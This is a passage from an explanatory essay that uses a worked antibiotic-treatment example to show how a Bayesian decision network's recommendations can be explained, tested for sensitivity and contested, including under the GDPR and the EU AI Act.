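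This is easier to follow than an expected utility, and it works well when one option meets every goal. But the antibiotic makes recovery more likely while failing the goal of avoiding unnecessary drugs. Fan and Toni also allow ranked goals, but if recovery ranked first, the antibiotic would be chosen even after a negative test, because it still raises the chance of recovery by 4 percentage points. Withholding it makes sense only if someone has decided how much a given chance of recovery is worth compared with avoiding the drug.

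### Weight of evidence

The negative test changed the decision from treating to withholding. Weight of evidence measures how much it contributed. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the definition is:

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A negative result has probability 0.2 if the patient is infected and 0.9 if not, so its weight in favour of infection is log(0.2/0.9), or −1.50 with natural logarithms. A positive result has a weight of log(0.8/0.1), or +2.08. Adding the weight to the logarithm of the odds before the test gives the logarithm of the odds afterwards:

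| | Odds of infection | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Threshold for treating | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| After a negative test | 0.095 | −2.35 |
| After a positive test | 3.43 | +1.23 |

The threshold is the probability of 0.2 from the previous section, rewritten as odds. As the table shows, the explanation has to include it because weight of evidence concerns the infection, not the drug. A weight of −1.50 means little to someone who doesn't know that −0.54 would have been enough to change the decision.

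This measure usefully separates the evidence from the starting probability, or base rate, which people often neglect. A positive test multiplies the odds of infection by 8 on any ward. But on a ward where only 1% of patients are infected, it raises the probability to just 7%, and the system would still withhold the drug. A doctor told only the final 7% could not tell whether the test was weak or the infection rare.

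Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who used a tool built on this idea. Most managed to answer questions with it, but some struggled with the concept of a prior probability. The study was small, but its participants work with such models professionally, so doctors might well find the concept at least as hard.

Weights also depend on the order in which evidence is entered when the pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a nurse reads the same test strip twice. Whichever reading is entered first has a weight of −1.50, and the other adds nothing because it was predictable from the first. The total is correct in either order, but a list of contributions would make one of two identical readings look decisive and the other worthless.

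### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis changes the network's numbers and checks whether the decision changes with them. After a negative test, the system withholds the drug. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Number | Current value | Giving the drug becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate before the test | 0.3 | Above 0.53 |
| Share of infections the test detects | 0.8 | Below 0.475 |
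| False positive rate | 0.1 | Above 0.66 |
| Recovery if infected, with the drug | 0.9 | (No value is enough) |
| Recovery if infected, without the drug | 0.4 | (No value is enough) |
| Recovery if uninfected, with the drug | 0.8 | Above 0.862 |
| Recovery if uninfected, without the drug | 0.8 | Below 0.738 |
| Penalty for the drug | 10 | Below 4.3 |

Large errors in the test's accuracy can leave the decision unchanged, and no error in infected patients' recovery rates would reverse it. The decision is much more sensitive to errors about uninfected patients, because they make up 91% of those who test negative. If the drug raised their chance of recovery by just over 6 percentage points, perhaps by helping with another illness, the system should give it.

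The two 0.8s cancelled out in the short explanation, so a doctor who read only "50 × P(B=1) − 10" could not see or challenge the assumption on which the decision most depends. An explanation of an action should therefore mention any effect assumed to be zero in the network if a small change to it would reverse the choice.

Changing one number at a time can also make a decision look safer than it is. Raising the infection rate to 0.45 doesn't change the decision, and neither does lowering the test's detection rate to 0.7, but making both changes does. Checking combinations is easy in a network this small, but hard in general. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) shows that deciding whether a given set of changes would move a probability by less than a given amount is at least as hard as estimating the probability itself, which can already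 be slow in a large network. The paper gives approximate methods, which can be tight for networks shaped like trees.

### Same-decision probability

Sensitivity analysis asks what happens if the network is wrong. Even if all its numbers are right, a new observation could change the decision. The same-decision probability is the chance that it wouldn't:

SDP = Σ_h [the choice is the same after seeing h] × P(h | e)

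Here h ranges over the possible results of the new observation, and the bracket is 1 if the choice stays the same and 0 if it changes. Suppose the hospital could run a perfect laboratory culture on the patient with a negative test. With probability 0.913, the culture would find no infection and the system would still withhold the drug. Otherwise the system would give the drug, so the same-decision probability is 0.913.

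For an untested patient, the same-decision probability is only 0.3. The system gives the drug, but 70% of cultures would reverse that decision. Treating is still the right decision if no culture is available. A low same-decision probability is a reason to look for more evidence before acting. Someone who read it as the probability that the action is right would wrongly leave the patient untreated.

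Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, show that the same-decision probability can reveal how stable a decision is when the probability of the event alone does not. In one of their examples, a computer system responds to a suspected intrusion if the probability of an intrusion is at least 50%. Two of its four sensors have raised an alarm. With one set of sensors, the probability is 77.5%, but there is a 22% chance that reading the other two would reverse the decision. With another set, the probability is only 59.9%, but the decision is more stable because the remaining sensors are too weak to change it.

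*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) uses the same-decision probability to explain whether someone is ready to make a decision. This depends on what else they could observe. If the only further observation available for the patient with a negative test were a second quick test, with errors independent of the first, the probability would be 0.84. This is lower than for the culture, even though the culture is more accurate, because the second test would sometimes reverse the decision by mistake.

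It may also depend on the threshold, the subject of the paper *Same-Decision Probability*. After a second quick test, the patient's probability of infection would be either 2% or 43%. Setting the drug's penalty at 20 would give a threshold of 0.4 and the same 0.84. Setting it at 25 would give a threshold of 0.5, and no result of the second test could change the decision.

### Value of information

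An observation can be likely to change the decision and still be worth little. Its value of information, called the value of clairvoyance when the observation is perfect, is the expected gain in the score. After a negative test, a perfect culture would find an infection with probability 0.087. The system would then give the drug and gain 40 points (50 for the extra recovery, minus the penalty), so the culture is worth 0.087 × 40, or about 3.5 points.

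| Patient | Choice | Same-decision probability with a culture | Value of the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test | Withhold | 0.913 | 3.5 |
| No test | Treat | 0.3 | 7 |
| Positive test | Treat | 0.774 | 2.3 |

The culture is more likely to change the decision after a positive test than after a negative one, but it is worth less after a positive test because it can then only save an uninfected patient from the 10-point penalty. After a negative test, it can find an infection that would otherwise have gone untreated. Similarly, the second quick test is almost twice as likely as the culture to reverse a decision to withhold the drug, but it is worth only 1.9 points.

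An explanation can therefore include advice about what to do next. For the patient with a negative test, the advice might be to withhold the drug unless a culture is available with a burden of less than 3.5 points. This assumes that waiting for the culture does no harm, which is often false for a serious infection.

Valuing observations one at a time can miss useful combinations. If two symptoms are each twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones, finding one of them after a negative test might raise the probability of infection to 16%. That is still below the threshold, so checking for that symptom alone has no value. Finding both would raise the probability to 28% and change the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for choosing observations look only one step ahead. They prove that computing the value of a whole set of observations is as hard, in the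 worst case, as computing the same-decision probability, which is in a class of problems thought to be much harder than NP-complete ones. Their exact algorithm for the same-decision probability still worked on some artificial networks with 100 variables.

### Putting the calculation into words

Researchers have been trying to turn networks' calculations into sentences since the 1980s, and Lacave and Díez describe many of these attempts. PATHFINDER, an early medical system, drew bars showing the weight of evidence each possible finding gave for one disease over another. INSITE removed findings to see how much the conclusion changed, then looked for the chains of nodes that had carried their influence. BANTER described the strongest and shortest of these chains in words, and its successor B2 added diagrams and let users ask hypothetical questions. DIAVAL, a system for heart disease, let doctors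 use menus to move from a diagnosis to its causes and effects.

Even choosing words to describe a change in probability was difficult. One method used "a great deal more likely" whenever a probability had increased at least fivefold. It would use that phrase for a rise from 1% to 5%, but only "much more likely" for the rise from 30% to 77% after a positive antibiotic test. A later experiment found that people choose words based more on the difference between the two probabilities than on their ratio.

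Lacave and Díez concluded that none of the methods was satisfactory for end users. None supported a real dialogue or adapted to how much the user already knew.

*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) develops INSITE's approach for emergency doctors who have little time. Its network predicts whether an injured patient will develop coagulopathy, a condition in which the blood doesn't clot properly. The explanation has three levels. The first lists the most important findings for and against the prediction, the second shows the unobserved variables they act through, such as the severity of tissue injury, and the third shows how each finding affects those variables.

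The program measures how important each finding is by removing it and checking how much the prediction changes. This can fail when findings overlap. If either of two findings would be enough to establish a conclusion, removing one changes nothing, so the program may leave both out. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem but accept it because the method is fast. The program's wording can also mislead. In one example, it describes a patient's 11% risk of coagulopathy as a 14% increase over the average patient. The average is just under 10%, so the increase is less than 2 percentage points.

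Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, follow the evidence through the network instead. They start from message passing, a standard method of calculating posteriors in which each node sends its neighbours a summary of what the evidence implies for them. Their program does the following:

1. It finds the paths from the observed nodes to the node in question.
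2. At each probability table along a path, it works out how the incoming evidence changes the odds of the next node, and divides out whatever the table would have implied without that evidence.
3. It checks whether the paths can be treated separately. If multiplying their individual effects gives roughly the same answer as combining them, each path becomes its own argument. Otherwise, they stay together.
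4. It ranks the arguments by how much they change the log-odds and puts the strongest into sentences.

The third step matters when causes work only together. Suppose a lamp lights only if two switches are both on, and each is on half the time. Learning that one switch is on triples the odds that the lamp is lit, from 1/3 to 1. If the program treated the second switch as a separate argument, it would triple the odds again to 3, or a probability of 75%, even though the lamp is certain to be lit with both switches on. The program therefore presents the two switches as one argument.

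For the patient with a negative test, there is only one path, and its strength is 1.50, the size of the weight of evidence. The program would report that the test is negative and that this makes the absence of infection "strongly" more likely. It uses "strongly" for any change in the log-odds between 1 and 10, which ranges from roughly tripling the odds to multiplying them by 22,000.

With more complicated evidence, the combined arguments only approximate the network's answer. Sevilla and colleagues tested seven networks with between 5 and 37 nodes and found average errors in probability of 0.07 to 0.14. The ranking of probabilities was mostly right, with correlations of at least 0.92, so the arguments probably identify the right reasons. But errors this large can affect which action the arguments support. After a negative test, the probability of infection is only 0.11 below the threshold,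 so an error larger than that could give the doctor an explanation that supports the opposite action. The program should take the decision from the exact calculation and use the arguments only to describe it.

### When one cause explains away another

Readers have particular trouble when two causes could explain the same effect. Suppose a patient has a fever when, and only when, they have the bacterial infection or flu. Flu affects 20% of patients, independently of the infection. For a patient with a fever and a negative result on the antibiotic network's test, the probability of infection is 32%, so the system gives the drug. If a flu test then comes back positive, the flu fully accounts for the fever, so the probability of infection falls back to 8.7% and the system withholds the drug.

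This is called explaining away. Flu doesn't prevent the infection, and there is no arrow between them. Flu makes the infection less likely only because it could account for the fever, so the explanation needs to mention the fever. Otherwise, a reader told that "the patient has flu, so infection is less likely" may think that flu prevents infection, or may know that the two illnesses are independent and conclude that the system has made a mistake.

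In one of the older templates reviewed by Lacave and Díez, the explanation is that two causes may each produce an effect and that, because one explains it, "there is no evidence for" the other. For a patient whose flu explains a fever, this is right that the fever is no longer evidence for the infection. But it could suggest that the infection has been ruled out, when its probability has only returned to what it was without the fever. Sevilla and colleagues offer a contrastive version, which first gives the usual conclusion and then explains why this case is different. Here, the explanation might be that a fever would usually point to infection, but the flu accounts for it in this patient. This wording is better because it mentions the fever, which connects the two illnesses.

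### How people respond to the explanations

A 1980s experiment with MYCIN, an early medical expert system, found that doctors were very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they didn't understand how the machine had reached it. This suggests that explanations should increase trust. Kyrimi and colleagues tested this idea by showing ten real trauma cases to 16 clinicians. The clinicians assessed each case on their own, then again with the network's prediction. For half of the cases, they also got the three-level explanation.

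The explanation made no detectable difference to the clinicians' trust in the prediction, and they planned the same actions as before. But for patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation judged the condition more likely than those who saw only the prediction. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was one of several comparisons. The clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, but many found the third level too wordy.

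The actions may not have changed because the clinicians were experienced, or because the standard treatment for a badly injured patient doesn't depend much on this prediction. Another possible reason is that the explanation covered only the probability of coagulopathy and didn't compare the available treatments. A more serious limitation is that the study included only cases the network had predicted correctly, so it cannot show whether an explanation helps doctors notice when the network is wrong.

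Sevilla and colleagues compared their method with that of Kyrimi and colleagues and with a simple statement of the probabilities before and after the evidence. They recruited 25 people in computer science and engineering, kept 21 of them, and used a small network about lung disease. On a five-point scale for how well the explanation helped them understand, participants gave the new method 4.1, the simple statement 3.24 and the older method 3.15. They preferred the new method in 27 of 41 comparisons. These results reflect participants' opinions about their understanding, and the researchers did not test whether participants could predict what the network would do with different evidence. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods*, which compared four ways of explaining Bayesian networks, also measured perceived understanding.

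In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska compared several explanation tools by showing them to doctors from emergency and infectious disease departments. The doctors found the Bayesian network unhelpful and too demanding, but both groups liked SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. SHAP does not show how the inputs act through the network, so the doctors' preference suggests that they may not want that much detail.

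The largest study so far is *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025). The researchers gave 124 members of the public a short introduction to Bayesian networks and a quiz, then a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one produced by Sevilla's method. Most of the 88 participants in the final analysis agreed that the explanation was clear and increased their trust. But there was no control group, the questions differed before and after the explanation, and the researchers excluded everyone who got more than one of the five quiz questions wrong. The study shows that people who grasp the basics like these explanations, but not how much the explanations improve understanding.

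The quiz shows more about where readers go wrong. Only 65% could pick out an example of a node. Of the 121 people who answered, 22 thought a node was a probability and 16 thought it was an arrow. Another 15 believed that evidence could not travel against the direction of an arrow, so they would not have understood how a test result can change the probability of the disease that caused it. Babakov and colleagues left explaining away out of the introduction because they thought it too difficult, even though their accident cases depended on it.

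Some participants also noticed that the words did not match the numbers. In one case, the probability of severe damage to the car rose from 12.8% to 55.3%, while the text described a path that "weakly" raised it. The mismatch arose because "weakly" described the effect of a single path, while the percentages reflected all of the evidence together. Participants asked to see how much the probability changed at each step, and many wanted to know where the starting probabilities came from.

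## What it takes to contest a decision

A patient who is refused the antibiotic after a negative test can contest the refusal, which means trying to show that it was wrong. Or they can accept that it was right and try to change something about their own situation so that the system gives a different answer, which researchers call recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, observe that recourse has become a large field of research, while contesting has lacked even a clear definition.

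Suppose that most of the drug's 10-point penalty comes from a bad reaction with another medicine on the patient's record. A patient who takes that medicine could agree to stop, which might cut the penalty to 4 points. The drug's expected benefit after a negative test is 4.3 points, so the system would then give the drug. Changing the decision in this way is called recourse. A patient who has never taken the medicine could instead contest the decision by pointing out that the record is wrong, and correcting that mistake would change the calculation in the same way.

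Painting a positive line on the test strip would also get the patient the drug. This would be neither a challenge nor recourse, which in this sense has to change the underlying facts as well as the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant who pays off other debts becomes more likely to repay the new loan.

### Two standards for a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues start from a fact that the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let y be 1 if the fact holds and 0 if not, and let x stand for the person's features, such as income. There are then two kinds of correct decision:

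- Normatively correct: d* = y
- Epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if P(y=1 | x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The normatively correct decision, d*, is the one the decision-maker would make if they knew the fact. The epistemically correct decision, d(x), is the one that the features x support, given a threshold τ for how probable the fact must be. The actual decision may differ from both because it depends on a model's estimate of that probability and on the features on record, either of which may be wrong. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d* and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x).

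In the antibiotic network, y is the infection, x is the test result and τ is 0.2. If the network's numbers are right, refusing the drug after a negative test is epistemically correct for every patient. It is still normatively wrong for the 8.7% who are infected, so a normative mistake doesn't mean that anybody reasoned badly.

Both definitions hold decision-makers to their own principles, whatever those are. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this as practical, because most disputes never reach a court and a bank has reason to change its decision once somebody shows that it has broken its own rule.

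### Why common explanations show only a nearby error

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that when an explanation of a model clashes with common sense, there is a mistake somewhere, but it may not be in the decision the person wants to overturn. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people contest a model's decisions, reasoning that such a clash must mean the model made a mistake.

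Their first example is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Their model, trained on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, rejected someone who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. If two such similar applications deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be accepting the larger loan, in which case the rejection stands.

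They also construct an example of this. A bank wants to lend to people whose true chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its faulty model accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75 and rejects everyone else. An applicant at 0.2 can correctly point out that a very similar person at 0.26 gets a loan, but neither of them should get one.

LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one person and reports a weight for each input. For the same German applicant, it gave loan size a positive weight, which would mean that asking for more money makes someone a safer borrower. This is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that some of the model's probabilities are wrong, and they can be wrong without changing any decision. In the constructed case, the model's estimate decreases between 0.5 and 0.7 when it should increase, but everyone in that range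 deserves a loan and gets one.

These examples show what can go wrong in principle, but not how often it does. The German model was a deliberately overfitted decision tree with 68% accuracy, which is lower than the 70% that approving everybody would have achieved.

The argument is less convincing for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision. Suppose a model rejects everyone who meets certain conditions, but an applicant knows a valid reason why some of these people should get a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues say that this conflict, too, proves only that the model is wrong about a nearby case. But in their counterexample, the reason doesn't apply to the applicant. If it did, the rejection would be wrong. A doctor who knows that everyone with a positive blood culture should get the antibiotic, and that this patient's culture is positive,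 has enough evidence to overturn the refusal. But the doctor wouldn't need the Anchors explanation, so the method still contributes little.

For the patient with a negative test, the counterfactual explanation is that a positive test would have led to treatment. The patient learns from this that the refusal depended on the test, so the result is worth checking. The explanation is not evidence of an error, since the two results should lead to different decisions.

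All three methods look only at how the model's output responds to its inputs. An explanation taken from the network itself includes the 0.3, the 0.2 and the 10, so a doctor can check the 0.3 against the ward's records. Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for methods that look inside a model as well, but they don't prove it.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision, none of which requires the challenger to see inside the model.

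The simplest ground for contesting a decision is a wrong input. If the model is right and the corrected input leads to a different decision, the original decision was epistemically wrong. A decision-maker who rejects this argument has to question their own model. To find such errors, people need to see the data held about them and to try a limited number of alternative inputs. A Bayesian network has an advantage here because it can work with an input missing. If the patient's sample was spoiled, the system drops the test result and the probability of infection goes back to 0.3, so nobody has to guess what a good sample would have shown.

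A decision that is right given the system's inputs can also change when someone adds a fact the system doesn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They justify using it by the principle of total evidence, which is that beliefs should take account of everything known. They also offer a proof that, if the probabilities are accurate, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

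The proof works only for a threshold of 0.5, but the antibiotic's threshold is 0.2. Assuming again that patients have a fever exactly when they have the infection or flu, a system that ignores fever treats none of the patients with a negative test and is wrong for 8.7% of them. A system that takes fever into account treats the 27% of these patients who have a fever. Only about a third of those it treats are infected, so it is wrong for about 18% of the patients with a negative test.

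The extra evidence is still worth using because it raises the average score by 1.7 points. It prevents missed infections, which lose 40 points each, but leads to more unnecessary prescriptions, which lose 10 each. The reason to use overruling evidence is therefore that it improves the expected score, not that it reduces the number of mistakes.

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Many models can fit the same data equally well and still give different predictions for a particular person. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to train a random sample of these models and report how many give each prediction. Suppose 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant a loan and 30 approve it. At least 30 of the models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so a model picked at random from the sample has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

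This minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never be more than 50%. The bound therefore cannot show that a decision was probably wrong, which makes multiplicity a weak reason to reverse it. Multiplicity is still a good reason to review a decision, because it can show that the decision was nearly arbitrary.

Counting models also ignores how strongly each one supports its decision. Suppose that, of three equally good sets of ward records, two give an infection rate of 30% and the third gives 60%. After a negative test, the network based on the third set gives a 25% probability of infection and recommends the drug, while the other two recommend withholding it. Averaging over the three gives a rate of 40% before the test and a probability of 13% after it, and the decision is still to withhold the drug.

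### Which parts of the network can be challenged

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude disputes over the decision-maker's principles from their framework. For example, a student who thinks that using AI in an exam shouldn't count as cheating is disputing the school's rule, so the framework doesn't cover their case.

Other accounts are broader. Henin and Le Métayer, in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), let people challenge a decision by appealing to norms, and their tool Algocate produces evidence for and against it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept the idea but consider the tool hard to use, because someone has to state all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), extend the idea to how people build a system.

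A causal decision network makes some of these broader challenges precise because it represents the decision-maker's goals as numbers. The table lists complaints that a patient might make if they are denied the drug after a negative test, with each complaint changing one thing. The limits for the probability tables and the penalty come from the earlier sensitivity analysis.

| Part of the network | Complaint | When it reverses the refusal |
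|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The sample was spoiled | Always, as P(B=1) returns to 0.3 |
| Edge from B to T | The test doesn't respond to this bacterium | Always, as P(B=1) returns to 0.3 |
| Table for T | The test misses more than 20% of infections | If it misses more than 52.5% |
| Table for B | More than 30% of patients are infected | If more than 53% are |
| Table for R | The drug helps infected patients more than assumed | Never |
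| Missing variable | The network ignores a symptom | If the symptom is over 2.6 times as common in infected patients |
| Utilities | The drug's penalty is too high | If it should be below 4.35 |
| List of actions | The system ignored another treatment | If that treatment scores above 76.5 |

Striking out the spoiled test and deleting the edge both lead to the decision for an untested patient, which is to give the drug. But a spoiled sample affects one patient, whereas a test for the wrong bacterium has given the hospital misleading results for everyone it tested.

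The complaints about the tables for T and B are harder to establish than they look. The system would give the drug after either test result if more than 53% of patients were infected, or if the test missed more than 52.5% of infections. In both cases, the challenger has to show that the test wasn't worth running.

Contesting the infection rate requires data. Suppose the rate of 30% came from 100 earlier patients, and 12 of the 20 patients tested this month were infected. Pooling all 120 gives a rate of 35%, which is still too low to reverse the refusal. The doctor would have to show that the earlier patients are no longer a good guide, perhaps because of an outbreak. This month's rate of 60% would then apply on its own, and it is high enough to reverse the decision.

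The complaint that the hospital underrates the drug's benefit to infected patients cannot succeed by itself, even if it is correct. If all infected patients recovered with the drug and none without it, the expected benefit after a negative test would still be only 8.7 points, less than the penalty of 10.

The same complaint can help when combined with another. An infection rate of 45% would not reverse the refusal on its own, but it would if the drug also raised infected patients' chance of recovery by 70 percentage points instead of 50.

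When the network omits a variable, the patient has to explain why it matters, because the hospital usually has no model that includes it. If the symptom and the test result are independent given infection status, the patient only needs to show how many times as common the symptom is in infected patients as in uninfected ones. Fever is five times as common in infected patients, which is enough to reverse the refusal, but a ratio of two is not.

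People can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about the utilities. Part of the penalty might represent antibiotic resistance, which mostly harms other people. If only 3 of the 10 points concerned the patient's own health, a patient who thinks doctors should consider only their patient would set the threshold at 0.06 and want the drug. The hospital can fully understand this objection and still reject it, because no measurement can establish whose interests should count.

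Treatment could also be the better choice if the decision counts its effects on other people. Suppose an infected patient who goes untreated infects two others, each of whom loses 40 points because their chance of recovery falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the drug prevents this, treating an infection is worth 130 points instead of 50. The expected benefit after a negative test is then 11.3 points, which outweighs the penalty.

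The list of actions is easy to overlook because the system never reports actions that were left off it. For example, a milder antibiotic might have a penalty of 3 and raise infected patients' chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.8. After a negative test it would score 77.0, compared with 76.5 for no drug, so the system should prescribe it, even though the original comparison between the stronger drug and no drug would still be correct.

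None of these changes would satisfy a patient who objects to the hospital using the system at all. The network has no node for that choice, so the patient would have to take it up with the hospital.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the main right to contest automated decisions comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision relies on a contract or on the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) gives them at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't list anything the organisation has to disclose.

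The duty to disclose comes from Article 15(1)(h), which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The leading case on this right is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested her credit was very good. It said the rest was a trade secret.

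The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

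The hospital might meet this standard with a few sentences. It could explain that the negative test put the chance of infection at about 9%, that it gives the antibiotic only when the chance is above 20% because of the drug's drawbacks, and that a positive test would have led to treatment. A drawing of the antibiotic network would probably not be enough, because it shows what influences what but not which data the system used or how much they mattered. Handing over all the probability tables would not be enough either, at least for a large network.

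This explanation would help a patient challenge the test result, and the GDPR separately lets people check that the data held about them are correct. The explanation would be less useful for challenging the infection rate, because it doesn't mention the records the rate is based on. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose much more, including its formula and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, but the Court of Justice did not require that much disclosure.

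Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should also cover predictive multiplicity and the chance to try out alternative inputs. The Court's remark about different data comes close to covering alternative inputs, but the judgment doesn't mention multiplicity. The judgment also doesn't conflict with their criticism of counterfactual explanations, since the Court was deciding what people must be told, not what would win their case.

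Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. But it applies only to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

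A graph could help explain the main elements of a decision, but it wouldn't show the system's role, such as whether a doctor reviewed the recommendation or simply followed it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer group BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not itself give people a right to do so.

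Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. An amendment published on 24 July postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendment's text (Council of the EU, 2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, but it does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

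It is less clear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts many high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. This could also exempt them from Article 86.

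The patient in the antibiotic example may have neither right. If a doctor makes the final decision, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, unless the doctor merely approves whatever the system recommends. Article 86 probably doesn't apply either, because the Act deals with medical devices under Annex I, not Annex III.

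## Why latent variables without a meaning block a challenge

Most complaints a patient could make about the antibiotic network depend on knowing that B stands for infection. People know what counts as evidence of an infection. A patient who doesn't get the drug could ask for a laboratory culture or point out that their partner has the same illness, and a doctor could compare the 0.3 with the ward's records.

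Now suppose a program learned the network from data and called its hidden node Z17. The hospital explains that it withheld the drug because Z17 was probably 0. Z17 is a latent variable, as Infection is, but unlike Infection it is uninterpretable. The patient cannot dispute the 0, because nobody knows whether a culture, a partner's illness or anything else is evidence about Z17.

A hidden variable can look like infection in every available record without being infection. Z17 might tend to be 1 when the test is positive, and the drug might help most when Z17 is 1, but Z17 could still represent something else.

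### Two networks with identical predictions

Suppose that Z17 merely copies the test result. Here is a network with that hidden node, next to the original:

| | Infection network | Copy network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden node | B | Z17 |
| Probability that it is 1 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Positive test if it is 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Positive test if it is 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Recovery if it is 1, with the drug | 0.9 | 0.877 |
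| Recovery if it is 1, without the drug | 0.4 | 0.490 |
| Recovery if it is 0, with the drug | 0.8 | 0.809 |
| Recovery if it is 0, without the drug | 0.8 | 0.765 |

The two networks have the same graph, with arrows from the hidden node to the test and to recovery. In both, 31% of patients test positive. The copy network's four recovery rates are those that the infection network predicts for patients with a positive or negative test, with and without the drug, so every tested patient gets the same scores and the same decision from both networks. Untested patients also get the same scores and decision. In the copy network, they recover with probability 0.31 × 0.877 + 0.69 × 0.809 = 0.83 on the drug and 0.68 without it, as in the infection network.

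A randomised trial of the drug would not help distinguish the networks, because it would measure how many patients recover under do(a) for each test result, and the networks predict the same four numbers.

Each network has seven free numbers, but the hospital can observe only five: the share of positive tests and the four recovery rates. Infinitely many networks therefore fit the data exactly. In another of them, only 15% of patients have the hidden condition, but all of them recover with the drug and none without it. The test detects 80% of these cases. It also gives a false positive for 22% of the other patients, and those without the condition recover 80% of the time with or without the drug. The hidden condition in this network would be a much rarer and deadlier illness than the original infection.

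Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the general definition. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can never produce the same distribution of observations x:

P(x | θ₁) = P(x | θ₂) for every x ⇒ θ₁ = θ₂

A simulated coin is one of their examples of a model that fails this test. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses would reveal μ or σ.

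In the antibiotic example, a trial identifies the drug's effect but not the hidden variable. A system can therefore make good decisions using a hidden variable that could mean almost anything.

### The harm of calling the copy "infection"

In a network this small, anyone can see from the table that Z17 copies the test. In a large one, a developer might notice that Z17 behaves like an infection and label it "infection". The label would cause no problems at first. If a culture shows that a patient is infected and a doctor enters this as Z17 = 1, giving the drug scores 77.7 and withholding it scores 49.0. The infection network's scores are 80 and 40, so both networks recommend the drug.

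But suppose the drug becomes so scarce that its penalty rises from 10 to 45. For the same patient, the infection network scores the drug at 45 and no drug at 40, so the patient gets the drug. The copy network scores the drug at 42.7 and no drug at 49.0, so the patient doesn't get it. The copy network treats the culture as just another positive quick test, and about 23% of patients with a positive quick test are uninfected.

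The label can also lead to unnecessary treatment. If the penalty were only 3, the copy network would recommend the drug, by 77.9 to 76.5, for a patient who could not benefit from it because their culture had ruled out infection.

The copy network is also a bad guide to further testing. The quick test leaves nothing more to learn about Z17, so a culture appears worthless. In the infection network, a culture after a negative test is worth 3.5 points. If a doctor ran one anyway and it came back positive, the copy network could not calculate a posterior, because a negative test and Z17 = 1 have zero joint probability.

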